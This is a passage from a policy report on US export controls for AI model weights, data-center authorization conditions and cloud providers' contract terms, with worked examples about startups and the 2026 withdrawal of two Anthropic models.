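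The control did not cover openly published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that restricting such weights is difficult in practice because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Oddly, the exclusion meant that a Polish developer would need a licence to bring its weights home from an American data center if it kept them private, but not if it posted them online.

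AGORA's text of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) applies the EAR to 4E091 weights from any foreign data center that uses US-controlled chips, so developers could not avoid the control by training outside the United States. Fine-tuning a model abroad, or compressing it, would not have exempted it either.

### A Warsaw startup downloads its model

To see how the control would have affected a cloud provider, suppose the Polish-owned startup from the 2024 customer-identification example rents 32,500 H100s from an American neocloud for 90 days. That is enough to exceed the threshold, and the startup wants to take the weights to Poland, which was not one of the 18 allies.

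BIS gave neoclouds a role in this through "Red Flag 28", which it added to its list of warning signs for exporters. The red flag applied when a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and those allies. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that such a customer would export the weights without a licence, and that the provider would then have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

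So the neocloud would have needed to estimate the size of the run, find out who ultimately owned the startup and ask about its plans. The training could have gone ahead, but a careful neocloud would probably have blocked large outgoing transfers until it saw a licence, since a promise from the startup would have offered little protection once the file was in Warsaw.

If BIS refused the licence, the startup could leave the weights in the American data center and sell access from there. But it couldn't move the model, which had cost it about $176 million in rent, to a cheaper host in Poland. An American neocloud that knew this could charge more when the lease came up for renewal.

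A neocloud in Norway, one of the 18 allied countries, might have had to turn the startup away altogether. Companies that received chips under the rule's exception for allies had to certify that they would not rent them out to train 4E091 models for companies from outside the group unless BIS gave permission. The Norwegian firm would have accepted this condition to get its chips, possibly before the startup existed.

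Very few small developers train at this scale. For the rest, the main effect would have been extra questions from providers trying to work out whether a large lease might be used to train a 4E091 model.

### What BIS deleted, and what remains

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions. A neocloud could rely on a press release and ignore Red Flag 28, or it could keep asking its customers questions that no longer mattered to the government.

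The November 2026 rule removed classification 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms. Red Flag 28 depends on that classification, so it no longer applies to anything. The Warsaw startup can now generally download its weights without a licence.

BIS still has some power over models. Its 2025 guidance on training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence did not depend on 4E091. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which says the company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and the government doesn't have to publish it.

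### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between the government and developers of frontier models. Under section 3(c), as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

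Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

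Fable and Mythos were versions of the same model. Fable was on general sale with safeguards against hacking and other misuse, while Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but that the letter gave no details. A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned to general use by 1 July.

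The government's case rested on a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that Sacks compared to an operable cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. If this is accurate, speed mattered, because a months-long rulemaking would have left the model on sale to hostile intelligence services.

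Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can currently prevent all such jailbreaks.

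Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because neither side has published enough about the jailbreak. But even if the government's account is correct, a control on foreign nationals was a poor way to address the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

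Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The government therefore relied on one department's judgement when it withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, though it was still in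 the regulations then. 4E091 would not have helped much because it covered weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that section to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as the letter did.

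When a foreigner uses Anthropic's model, the user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Whether this is an export is a harder question, but BIS's earlier opinions on remote computing suggest that it is not. The House would also have had less reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if it were.

The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how the EAR treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. It would be strange if the similar possibility of distillation made chatting with a model a deemed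 export.

Rozenshtein was more open to the government's position, calling its legal framework "facially plausible". Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools covered by the EAR. That could support a ban on those particular answers, but a ban on all access would need evidence that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from harmless ones. Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but controlling only the weights would have left Fable on sale.

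A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the restrictions a week later.

### What clouds and customers had to do

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but businesses also use its models through cloud platforms and other companies' software. Under the reasoning behind Red Flag 28, a cloud company that knowingly kept serving the models to foreigners could have been helping with a violation. It would have had to turn the models off too, even if it knew little about the jailbreak.

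Customers had to work out where they were using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look beyond direct logins, because a coding tool or sales system might switch to a developer's newest model automatically. The firm told customers to check which foreign employees and contractors had access, reroute or disable the connections, and record when they had done so. It also told them to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the models through a managed service or secondary platform.

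A large bank has staff who can do this over a weekend, but a six-person startup that built its product on Fable may not even have known which version of the model its software was calling.

The cloud provider's role may have begun before the letter. Rozenshtein notes that the partner that reported the jailbreak was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. If the reports are right, Amazon reported the problem despite its investment, perhaps because it also had customers to protect from hackers. A cloud host may therefore report problems with a small developer's model even if it has invested in that developer.

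### Licensing without a published rule

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the restricted release as evidence that the government was not singling Anthropic out. No export letter was reported this time, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request after what had happened to Fable.

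The government reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, identified some basic things that remained unclear in October:

- which models the framework covers
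- who has been allowed to see it
- whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments

A small developer would need the answer to the first of these questions to know whether it had reason to worry. Under 4E091, it could estimate its training compute and compare the result with a published threshold. The threshold was a crude measure of danger, but the developer and its host could both look it up. The 2018 Act says that export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". An unpublished framework may be timely, but it is neither transparent nor predictable.

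The government might reasonably answer that an exact published test would be easy to game, and that a dangerous ability may appear in a model well below any compute threshold. Those are good reasons to test what models can do, but they don't explain why developers can't know who will test their models or what happens if a model fails. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard process for evaluating models, with remedies in proportion to the problem. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the EAR's temporary 0Y521 classification to publish the technical features that concern it. That would be faster than a full rulemaking and would give every developer the same information.

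### A small developer with one host

Suppose a 12-person company in Denver sells a model that finds flaws in software. Four of its engineers are foreign nationals, it has no lawyer, and it runs the model on 500 H100s from one neocloud. It used far less than 10^26 FLOP to train the model, but a letter like Anthropic's can apply to a model of any size.

If the company received one on a Friday evening, it would have to cut off those four engineers and every foreign customer before it could find anyone to explain the deemed export rules. It probably couldn't check its customers' nationalities any better than Anthropic could, so it would have to shut down the whole service. It might also need the neocloud to stop its own foreign technicians from accessing the weights. The neocloud could suspend the account as a precaution, which would lock out the American engineers trying to fix the problem.

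Anthropic still had other models to sell during the 18 days. The Denver company would have no revenue, and at $2.50 per chip-hour it would owe $540,000 in rent for the same period. Anthropic negotiated its way out, but the Denver company would struggle to do the same, since it has no relationship with the Commerce Secretary and few customers important enough to become "trusted partners".

Officials are unlikely to target the Denver company, since they have limited time for small developers and the known cases involve two of the largest. The company is more likely to suffer from a cautious host. A neocloud that has read about Fable may ask any customer with a hacking-related model for a lawyer's opinion on export law, and the company would have to pay for one or look for another host.

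The company could prepare cheaply for some of this by listing who has access to the weights, keeping a backup of its code and customer records outside the neocloud, and writing software that can block users by country. It could also ask the neocloud to agree in the contract to freeze outgoing transfers first and to suspend the account only if the government requires it. Blocking users by country does not identify a foreign national living in Ohio, so none of these steps would keep the model on sale if the company received a letter.

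## Trusted data center status and the conditions passed to tenants

An export licence usually covers particular goods going to a particular buyer, so a growing data center may need one licence after another while its tenants wait for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created validated end-user (VEU) status to avoid this. BIS vets the buyer once, and exporters can then ship approved goods to it without applying each time. In return, the buyer accepts conditions, some of which affect tenants when the buyer is a data center.

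The programme dates from 2007, according to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024). Until October 2024 it covered only companies in China and India, many of them chip factories. Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an, for example, could receive almost anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips. BIS added requirements when it opened the programme to data centers because, unlike a factory, a data center lets outsiders use its machines remotely.

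### Applying for the 2024 status

BIS set out the new Data Center VEU status in the Federal Register (2024). It was open to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under an arms embargo. At the time, that mostly meant countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Either the data center or an exporter acting for it could apply.

The application had to describe the data center's owners, security and staff vetting, and any business it did with military or sanctioned organisations. It also had to explain how much computing power each kind of use would need, how tenants would log in, and how the operator would keep Chinese-made equipment out of the building.

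The application item most relevant to tenants was "a list of current and potential customers of the data center". An applicant could omit the list only if a law prevented it from sharing it, or in similarly exceptional circumstances. A startup that had only asked for a price could therefore be named to the U.S. government without knowing it.

A committee with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application. It considered the applicant's record on export rules, its relationships with other companies and its willingness to accept inspections, and it could arrange a visit before deciding. It also considered whether the host country's government had given the United States assurances about how the data center would use the technology. A well-run data center could be refused because its government would not negotiate, but it could still get ordinary licences.

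BIS would send successful applicants a letter listing the approved goods and the conditions, which it would adapt to each site's risks. Its examples included barring people who worked for "entities and/or countries of concern" and limiting how much computing power such customers could rent. The data center would report to BIS every six months on its chips, its customers and how each customer used the chips. American officials could inspect the records on site, and BIS could change, suspend or revoke the status.

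BIS expected only about ten applications. It estimated that each would take 29.4 minutes of paperwork, its standard average for export applications, which must be far too low for one that includes a cybersecurity plan and a customer list.

### Universal and national status

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing to the whole world and split Data Center VEU status into two types. According to AGORA's text of the rule, universal status was for companies based in the United States or the 18 close allies, and it let them use one authorization in many countries. Companies based elsewhere, except in arms-embargoed countries and Macau, could apply for national status, which required a separate application for each country.

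The application process was also easier for companies seeking universal status. BIS aimed to decide their complete applications within 30 days and promised not to add conditions beyond the published ones. National applicants could face extra conditions depending on where they were, and BIS might first seek assurances from the host government. Even a company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a new site, so a startup hoping to rent there would have waited at least six months.

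If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status. This could have been awkward for a neocloud that operated an investor's chips, because its tenants would have depended on two approvals.

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set geographic caps for companies with universal status. A company could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

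Because the caps were percentages, they favoured large providers. A hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which was not one of the 18 allies. A neocloud with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there. A Warsaw startup that wanted to rent 3,000 chips in Poland could have done so from the hyperscaler but not from the neocloud, although its training run would have been equally dangerous with either provider.

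Such a cap makes sense if the aim is to keep most of the world's advanced computing power in allied countries, but complying with it shows very little about whether a particular tenant is safe.

### Conditions that reached tenants

The same supplement contains 19 numbered paragraphs of conditions and guidelines, which were still in the federal code in August 2026. Several of them would have affected tenants:

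- **Screening.** The data center had to carry out "ongoing monitoring, evaluation, and end user due diligence".
- **Training.** Without permission from BIS, it could not train a model covered by classification 4E091, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and the 18 allies. Nor could it rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside them.
- **Records.** It had to "generate logs and other records of usage" and keep its compliance records for five years.
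- **Inspection.** It had to cooperate with "BIS's auditing of records and facilities" and hand over records on request.

The training condition would have barred the Warsaw startup from training a model above 10^26 FLOP in an authorized data center unless BIS agreed. The words "in whole or in part" also covered a developer that split a run among several providers, though a provider that handled only a tenth of the run might not have realised that it was part of a larger one. Tenants could run finished models freely, and could fine-tune a 4E091 model using up to a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is about 8,100 H100s running for 90 days.

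A data center would have had to store a developer's 4E091 model weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, users could have reached them only through a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions. For a trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits, the six-month limit is about one megabit a second, which is slower than most home broadband. These rules would have protected the weights well against theft, but engineers used to logging in and copying files would have had to change how they worked.

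Another condition made the data center responsible for ensuring that nobody used its chips to enable human rights abuses, including through censorship or "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". This condition is closer to the harm than a test based on where a customer has its headquarters, but it is much harder to apply. Suppose a startup sells software that removes abusive posts, and one of its customers is a government that also uses it to remove criticism. The data center would have had to decide whether the startup was enabling censorship, and could have lost its own supply of chips if BIS disagreed. It could have avoided the problem by refusing the startup.

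The security requirements were expensive. Each data center had to meet the standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, pay for an outside assessment every year, and have either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A new neocloud with only a few tenants would have struggled to pay for this, so the status would probably have gone mainly to large providers.

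### How one condition would reach a startup in Riyadh

Suppose BIS had authorized a data center in Riyadh under the 2024 rule, and a Saudi startup rented 500 H100s there for 90 days from 1 January. BIS's letter to the data center would require a report every six months containing "a list of current customers with a description of their utilization".

The data center's operator knows that the startup kept 500 chips busy, but not what it was doing with them. The operator's lawyers therefore add a term to the rental contract requiring the startup to describe its work every month, allow the operator to share the description with "competent authorities", and accept suspension if it doesn't reply within five days. The lawyers chose these details, which BIS didn't ask for, so that the operator would always have something to report.

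The startup can read the contract, look up the regulation online, and find the data center on BIS's public list of validated end users, which gives the locations and the types of goods approved. It can't read BIS's letter unless the data center shows it, so it can't rule out that BIS did ask for monthly descriptions from this site.

The startup has some room to negotiate. Since the regulation mentions reports twice a year, it could ask to give its descriptions on the same schedule. It could also ask to describe its work in general terms, such as "training an Arabic language model", and to see its entry before the data center sends it. A longer deadline before suspension would probably matter most. But the data center can't agree to leave the startup out of the report, and a tenant with 500 chips is in a weak position to insist on these other terms.

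If the data center wrongly reports that the startup belongs to a Chinese company, the startup may never find out. The 2024 rule gave tenants no right to see or correct what the data center told BIS. If the mistake led to a suspension, the startup would have to dispute it with the data center under a contract the data center drafted.

The report would also come too late to stop a dangerous training run. The startup would finish training on 31 March and would have the model's weights for three and a half months before the report for the first half of the year was due on 15 July. The reports could help investigators trace a harmful model afterwards, but only the data center's own checks at the start could have prevented the training.

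### Renting from an authorized data center or an ordinary one

Now suppose the startup could choose between the authorized data center and one across town that needed an individual licence for each order of chips:

| | Authorized data center | Data center with individual licences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding chips | Exporters ship under the existing authorization | An exporter applies again, and BIS may refuse |
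| What BIS learns about tenants | Customer lists in the application and every six months | Depends on the application and the licence's conditions |
| What tenants can look up | The general requirements and the data center's entry on a public list | Usually very little, because licences are confidential |
| If BIS withdraws permission | Every later shipment under the status may stop | A refusal normally affects one order |

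A startup that expected to need more chips soon would usually be better off in an authorized data center. It might get its next thousand chips in weeks, while a data center without authorization was still waiting for a licence.

A startup with complicated ownership might do better at a data center without authorized status. An authorized data center would have more to lose from one doubtful tenant, because BIS could revoke the status under which it imported all its chips. Revocation is a realistic risk, since BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the wider VEU programme at the end of 2025, as Miller & Chevalier report. They were chip factories rather than data centers, and BIS presented the change as closing a loophole, so a company can lose the status even if it has kept to its conditions.

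Losing the status would mainly stop a data center from getting new chips. A tenant in the middle of a training run might not notice, but one that had reserved capacity for the following year could have to look elsewhere.

### Whether the status still exists

Between May 2025 and November 2026, a data center seeking trusted status would have found detailed instructions for universal and national authorizations, but they were part of a rule that BIS had already abandoned.

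The November 2026 rule almost certainly ended both, because their caps and training limits depended on classification 4E091, which no longer exists, and on the list of 18 allies, which Gayed reports BIS also deleted.

It is harder to tell what happened to the original 2024 status. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten much of section 748.15 of the EAR, which contained that status. To undo the changes, BIS could either restore the 2024 wording or remove data centers from the section altogether. Gayed's account contains support for both possibilities.

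The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention the status in its summary, but it presents the rescission as undoing the 2025 changes, which suggests that the older wording is back. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also describes the AI Diffusion Rule as updating an existing authorization. The 2024 status may well have survived, but a data center should confirm this with BIS before spending money on an application.

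Tenants have probably lost nothing, because BIS does not appear to have granted trusted status to any data center. Nixon Peabody found that BIS had publicly named none when the programme began, and every company on the list BIS printed with the 2024 rule had the older, general status. No later grant seems to be public.

Whether the 2024 status survived matters more to a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur, because exporters now need a licence to send it advanced chips. If it did, the neocloud could apply for the status and avoid a new licence for every order. It would still have to monitor its customers, because the 2024 wording bars a data center from using its chips for anything restricted by part 744 of the EAR, and BIS put the remote access rule in that part.

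### Similar conditions in licences and government deals

BIS can impose conditions on a data center through an ordinary licence, without granting it a special status. It did this in January 2026, when it required recipients of certain chips in China to screen their remote users. Under the same policy, the US government would receive 25 percent of the revenue from the chip sales, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Tenants of a Chinese cloud company might pay part of that through their rent, regardless of who they are or what they train.

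Governments have also negotiated conditions directly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is about 2.1 billion units of total processing performance, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many whole countries by the end of 2027.

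The department did not publish the detailed terms. A startup renting from Humain could guess that Humain has to report on its customers, but it couldn't check how often, or whether the terms restrict what the startup may train. Under Supplement No. 10, the startup could at least have read the standard conditions before signing a lease.

Conditions can also come through an investor. When Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, the two companies made a binding agreement on developing AI securely and responsibly, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. An American government requirement could therefore pass through both Microsoft and G42 before it reaches a startup in Abu Dhabi, and either company could make it stricter.

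Negotiated deals have advantages over a published programme. The two governments can agree on conditions for one site, change them as they learn more, and keep security arrangements secret. But G42 and Humain have close ties to their governments, which bargained with Washington at the highest level. A neocloud in Jordan with 2,000 chips is unlikely to get that kind of help. It would have to apply for a licence for each order, and the startups renting from it would have to wait.

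## Cloud companies' own rules for customers who train models

A developer not subject to any government conditions still has to accept its cloud provider's contract. The published standard terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud ban a range of harmful uses. Neither company's acceptable-use policy requires customers to test the models they train or to report large training runs. But the contracts give providers broad powers to cut customers off, and AWS can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

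Developers that lease large amounts of computing power often negotiate their own contracts, as Reflection AI did with SpaceX, and usually keep the details private. Cloud companies' standard terms matter most to developers that sign up online or are too small to bargain.

### Renting chips and using someone else's model

One cloud account can give a startup access to rented chips, the provider's own AI models and models from other companies. Each comes with different terms, which are easy to confuse. For example, Google's ban on building "competing" products mainly restricts what a startup can do with Google's own AI, but it could be misread as a ban on training a chatbot on Google's chips.

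| What the customer uses | Example | Main limits on AI developers | Does a developer training from scratch have to follow them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Amazon EC2, Google Compute Engine | General bans on illegal and harmful uses | Yes |
| The provider's own models | Amazon Nova, Google Gemini | Limits on using them to build other models | Only if it also uses those models, for instance to write training data |
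| Another company's model, sold through the cloud | Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The model owner's terms as well as the cloud company's | Only if it also uses that model |

In its service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, AWS (2026) forbids customers from using its AI services to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model", unless the service allows it. Its list of AI services includes Nova and Bedrock but not EC2, through which customers rent chips. A startup can therefore train a model on EC2 with text it has collected itself, but it generally can't use Nova to generate the training text. Read literally, the ban applies even to a startup training a small spam filter that poses no competitive threat to Amazon.

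Google Cloud bars customers from using its AI services, or their output, to develop "a similar or competing product or service". A startup that asked Gemini to fix a bug in the training code for its own chatbot might break this term. Google can immediately suspend a customer's use of the AI service if it suspects a violation.

Google's ban doesn't apply to customers who train their own models on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) without using Google's pre-trained models. Google's definition of "pre-trained models" excludes its openly released models, so a startup could presumably build on one of those, subject to that model's licence.

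Cloud companies' terms restrict distillation (training one model on another's output), which compute thresholds mostly miss. A startup that trained its own model on answers from Gemini, accessed through Google Cloud, would probably break Google's rule against using output to create similar models. But this rule has little to do with danger, because it would apply to a harmless mathematics tutor trained on Gemini's answers and not to a hacking model trained on other data.

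Google has relaxed the rule slightly. In December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) let customers use its models' output to fine-tune Google models where a service offered that feature, and by July 2026 it had added distillation. However, Google owns the intellectual property in the resulting model. A startup would have sole use of the model, but Google's ownership could worry the startup's investors.

Models from other companies come with further terms. On Bedrock, Anthropic bars customers from using its service to build a competing product, including by training competing models, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS can also tell a model's owner how a customer uses the model, but without sharing the customer's content. A startup developing a rival to Claude might not want Anthropic to know how much the startup uses Claude.

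A developer that only rents chips from AWS or Google can ignore most of these rules, but it should check other providers' terms for broader wording. Oracle's standard cloud agreement, for example, has barred customers from using its services, not just its AI models, to build products that compete with Oracle.

### How the AWS and Google terms compare

AWS (2026) last changed its main contract, the customer agreement, on 1 June 2026. It lists banned uses in a separate acceptable-use policy, which AWS (2021) has not changed since 1 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Google Cloud has a similar policy, which it has revised at least once since February 2026.

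| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Illegal or fraudulent activity, violating others' rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, spam | Illegal activity, violating others' rights, promoting terrorism or violence, non-consensual explicit images, malware, spam, interfering with Google's services |
| Rules on training in the acceptable-use policy | None | None |
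| Building rival models | No generating training content with AWS's AI services, unless the service allows it | No using Google's AI services or their output to develop similar or competing products, with an exception for its training platform |
| Monitoring | AWS may investigate suspected violations and ask for information | Google monitors its generative AI services for abuse |
| Notice before suspension | Two business days to remove prohibited content; none beyond the suspension notice itself for security risks and some other problems | None for suspected use of its AI services to build a rival |
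| Appeal | No procedure in the suspension or termination terms | No procedure in the acceptable-use policy |
| Changing the terms | New terms normally apply as soon as AWS posts them | Frequent changes |

These terms give neither company an open-ended right to read a customer's code. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide its services or comply with the law. It also promises not to use their content, or data about their individual usage, to compete with them. This partly addresses the concern that a startup's chip rentals could reveal its plans to a rival, though the startup would find it hard to prove that AWS had broken the promise.

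Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes how the company looks for abuse of its generative AI services. This monitoring could reveal that someone was asking Gemini for help with a cyberattack, but not what a customer was training on rented chips with its own software. Google added a term on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension section of its main contract in October 2024, according to its change log.

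A cloud provider's terms can easily change during a training run. Google Cloud lists changes to its service terms on 11 dates between January and July 2026. Many were trivial, such as renaming a product, but a startup without a lawyer would have had to read them all to know which ones mattered. AWS tells customers to check its website regularly for new terms. It promises 90 days' notice before weakening its reliability guarantees, but doesn't promise any notice before banning another use.

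Public law limits some of these private terms. Google's December 2025 terms include a procedure for customers in the European Economic Area to move to another provider without switching charges, as the EU's Data Act requires. The Warsaw startup could use it to leave Google if it disliked a new rule. Moving could still take months, and the procedure would be little help if Google suspended the account without warning.

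### Harmful uses and missing safety duties

These policies mostly concern what customers do with computers, such as sending spam or attacking other systems. They don't treat a model's potential abilities as a reason to forbid training it. A security company that trained a model to find flaws in its clients' software would probably comply with the AWS policy, even if the model could also help hackers. The company would break the policy if it helped someone use the model to attack a system.

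AWS's Responsible AI Policy comes closest to imposing a safety duty. Customers who use AWS's AI services for "consequential decisions", such as medical diagnosis or hiring, must assess the risks and arrange suitable testing and human oversight. AWS (2025) also bans using these services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

The policy applies to AWS's AI and machine learning services. It might therefore cover a developer that trains on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building models, but it is unlikely to cover one that only rents chips. The policy requires a clinic that uses Nova to help diagnose patients to test its system, but doesn't require this of a startup training a frontier model on EC2.

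Protecting model weights is also largely up to the customer. The AWS customer agreement makes customers responsible for securing and backing up their content, which would include model weights, and suggests encryption as one possible measure. This clarifies who is responsible after a theft but doesn't set a minimum security standard. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for authorized data centers would have limited how fast anyone could copy the most advanced models' weights out of the building.

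Customers have a reason to take precautions that AWS doesn't require. When AWS decides whether someone has broken its acceptable-use policy, it may consider how well the customer tries to prevent prohibited activity. A developer that has tested its model and blocks dangerous requests would be in a better position if a user misused the model.

The AWS and Google acceptable-use policies contain no AI safety conditions for model training of the kind that Heim and colleagues suggested. One reason may be that a provider can't easily check safety tests without looking at the customer's model, which AWS has promised not to do. The provider could still ask a developer renting 3,000 chips to confirm in writing that it will test the model and protect its weights, which would take little effort. A developer could lie, but the provider would then have a clear reason to end the contract.

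The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, doesn't seem to fill this gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They include Google and SpaceX, which rent out computing power, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. These steps concern the companies' own controls. An auditor might look at how SpaceX checks customers who rent its computing power, but the published deadlines don't call for that. It is unclear whether the accord asks for anything else regarding customers.

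### How AWS could cut off a startup

Suppose the 12-person Denver company that sells a model for finding software flaws rents its 500 H100s from AWS. A hospital complains that someone has used the model to break into its computers. AWS then has several options under its customer agreement and service terms:

- It can ask the company for information to verify that it is following the rules.
- If it reasonably believes that some of the company's content breaks the law or the acceptable-use policy, it can give the company two business days to remove it.
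- If it reasonably decides that the company's use of the service poses a security risk to someone else, it can suspend the account as soon as it notifies the company.
- It can end the contract with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason.
- It can end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

The two-day option seems designed for things like pirated films, which a customer can delete without closing its business. The Denver company has only one model, and if AWS asked it to remove the weights, it would have two days to persuade AWS that one user's crime did not make the whole model prohibited content.

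AWS can end a contract at a government's request without a court order, but it promises not to give a government the customer's content unless the law or a binding order requires it. An official who couldn't legally obtain a model's weights might therefore still get the customer's account closed by asking. AWS could refuse, but it would have to weigh keeping one small customer against its relationship with the government.

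How the contract ends also affects whether the company can recover its work. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps customers' content for 30 days and lets them retrieve it if they have paid their bills. AWS doesn't promise this if it ends the contract because of a serious breach or a government request. The company would be safer keeping a copy of its weights elsewhere, because it might be unable to download them after a sudden cut-off.

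During a suspension, AWS can also keep charging the company its rent, which is $30,000 a day at the assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The agreement rules out compensation for lost profits or for the service being unavailable. The company can ask AWS to reconsider, but the terms on suspension don't specify who would review the request or how soon.

### Known cases of providers cutting off customers

On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next day. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over the previous weeks, and said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove such posts. Parler sued but lost its request for an emergency order. It came back online with another host about five weeks after the cut-off.

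Parler had received warnings, and the reason was fairly specific. Amazon could also read the posts because they were on a public website. Collecting 98 examples of dangerous behaviour from a model still in training would be much harder.

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. *The Guardian* had reported in August that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. It had reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content, and found evidence that supported parts of the report.

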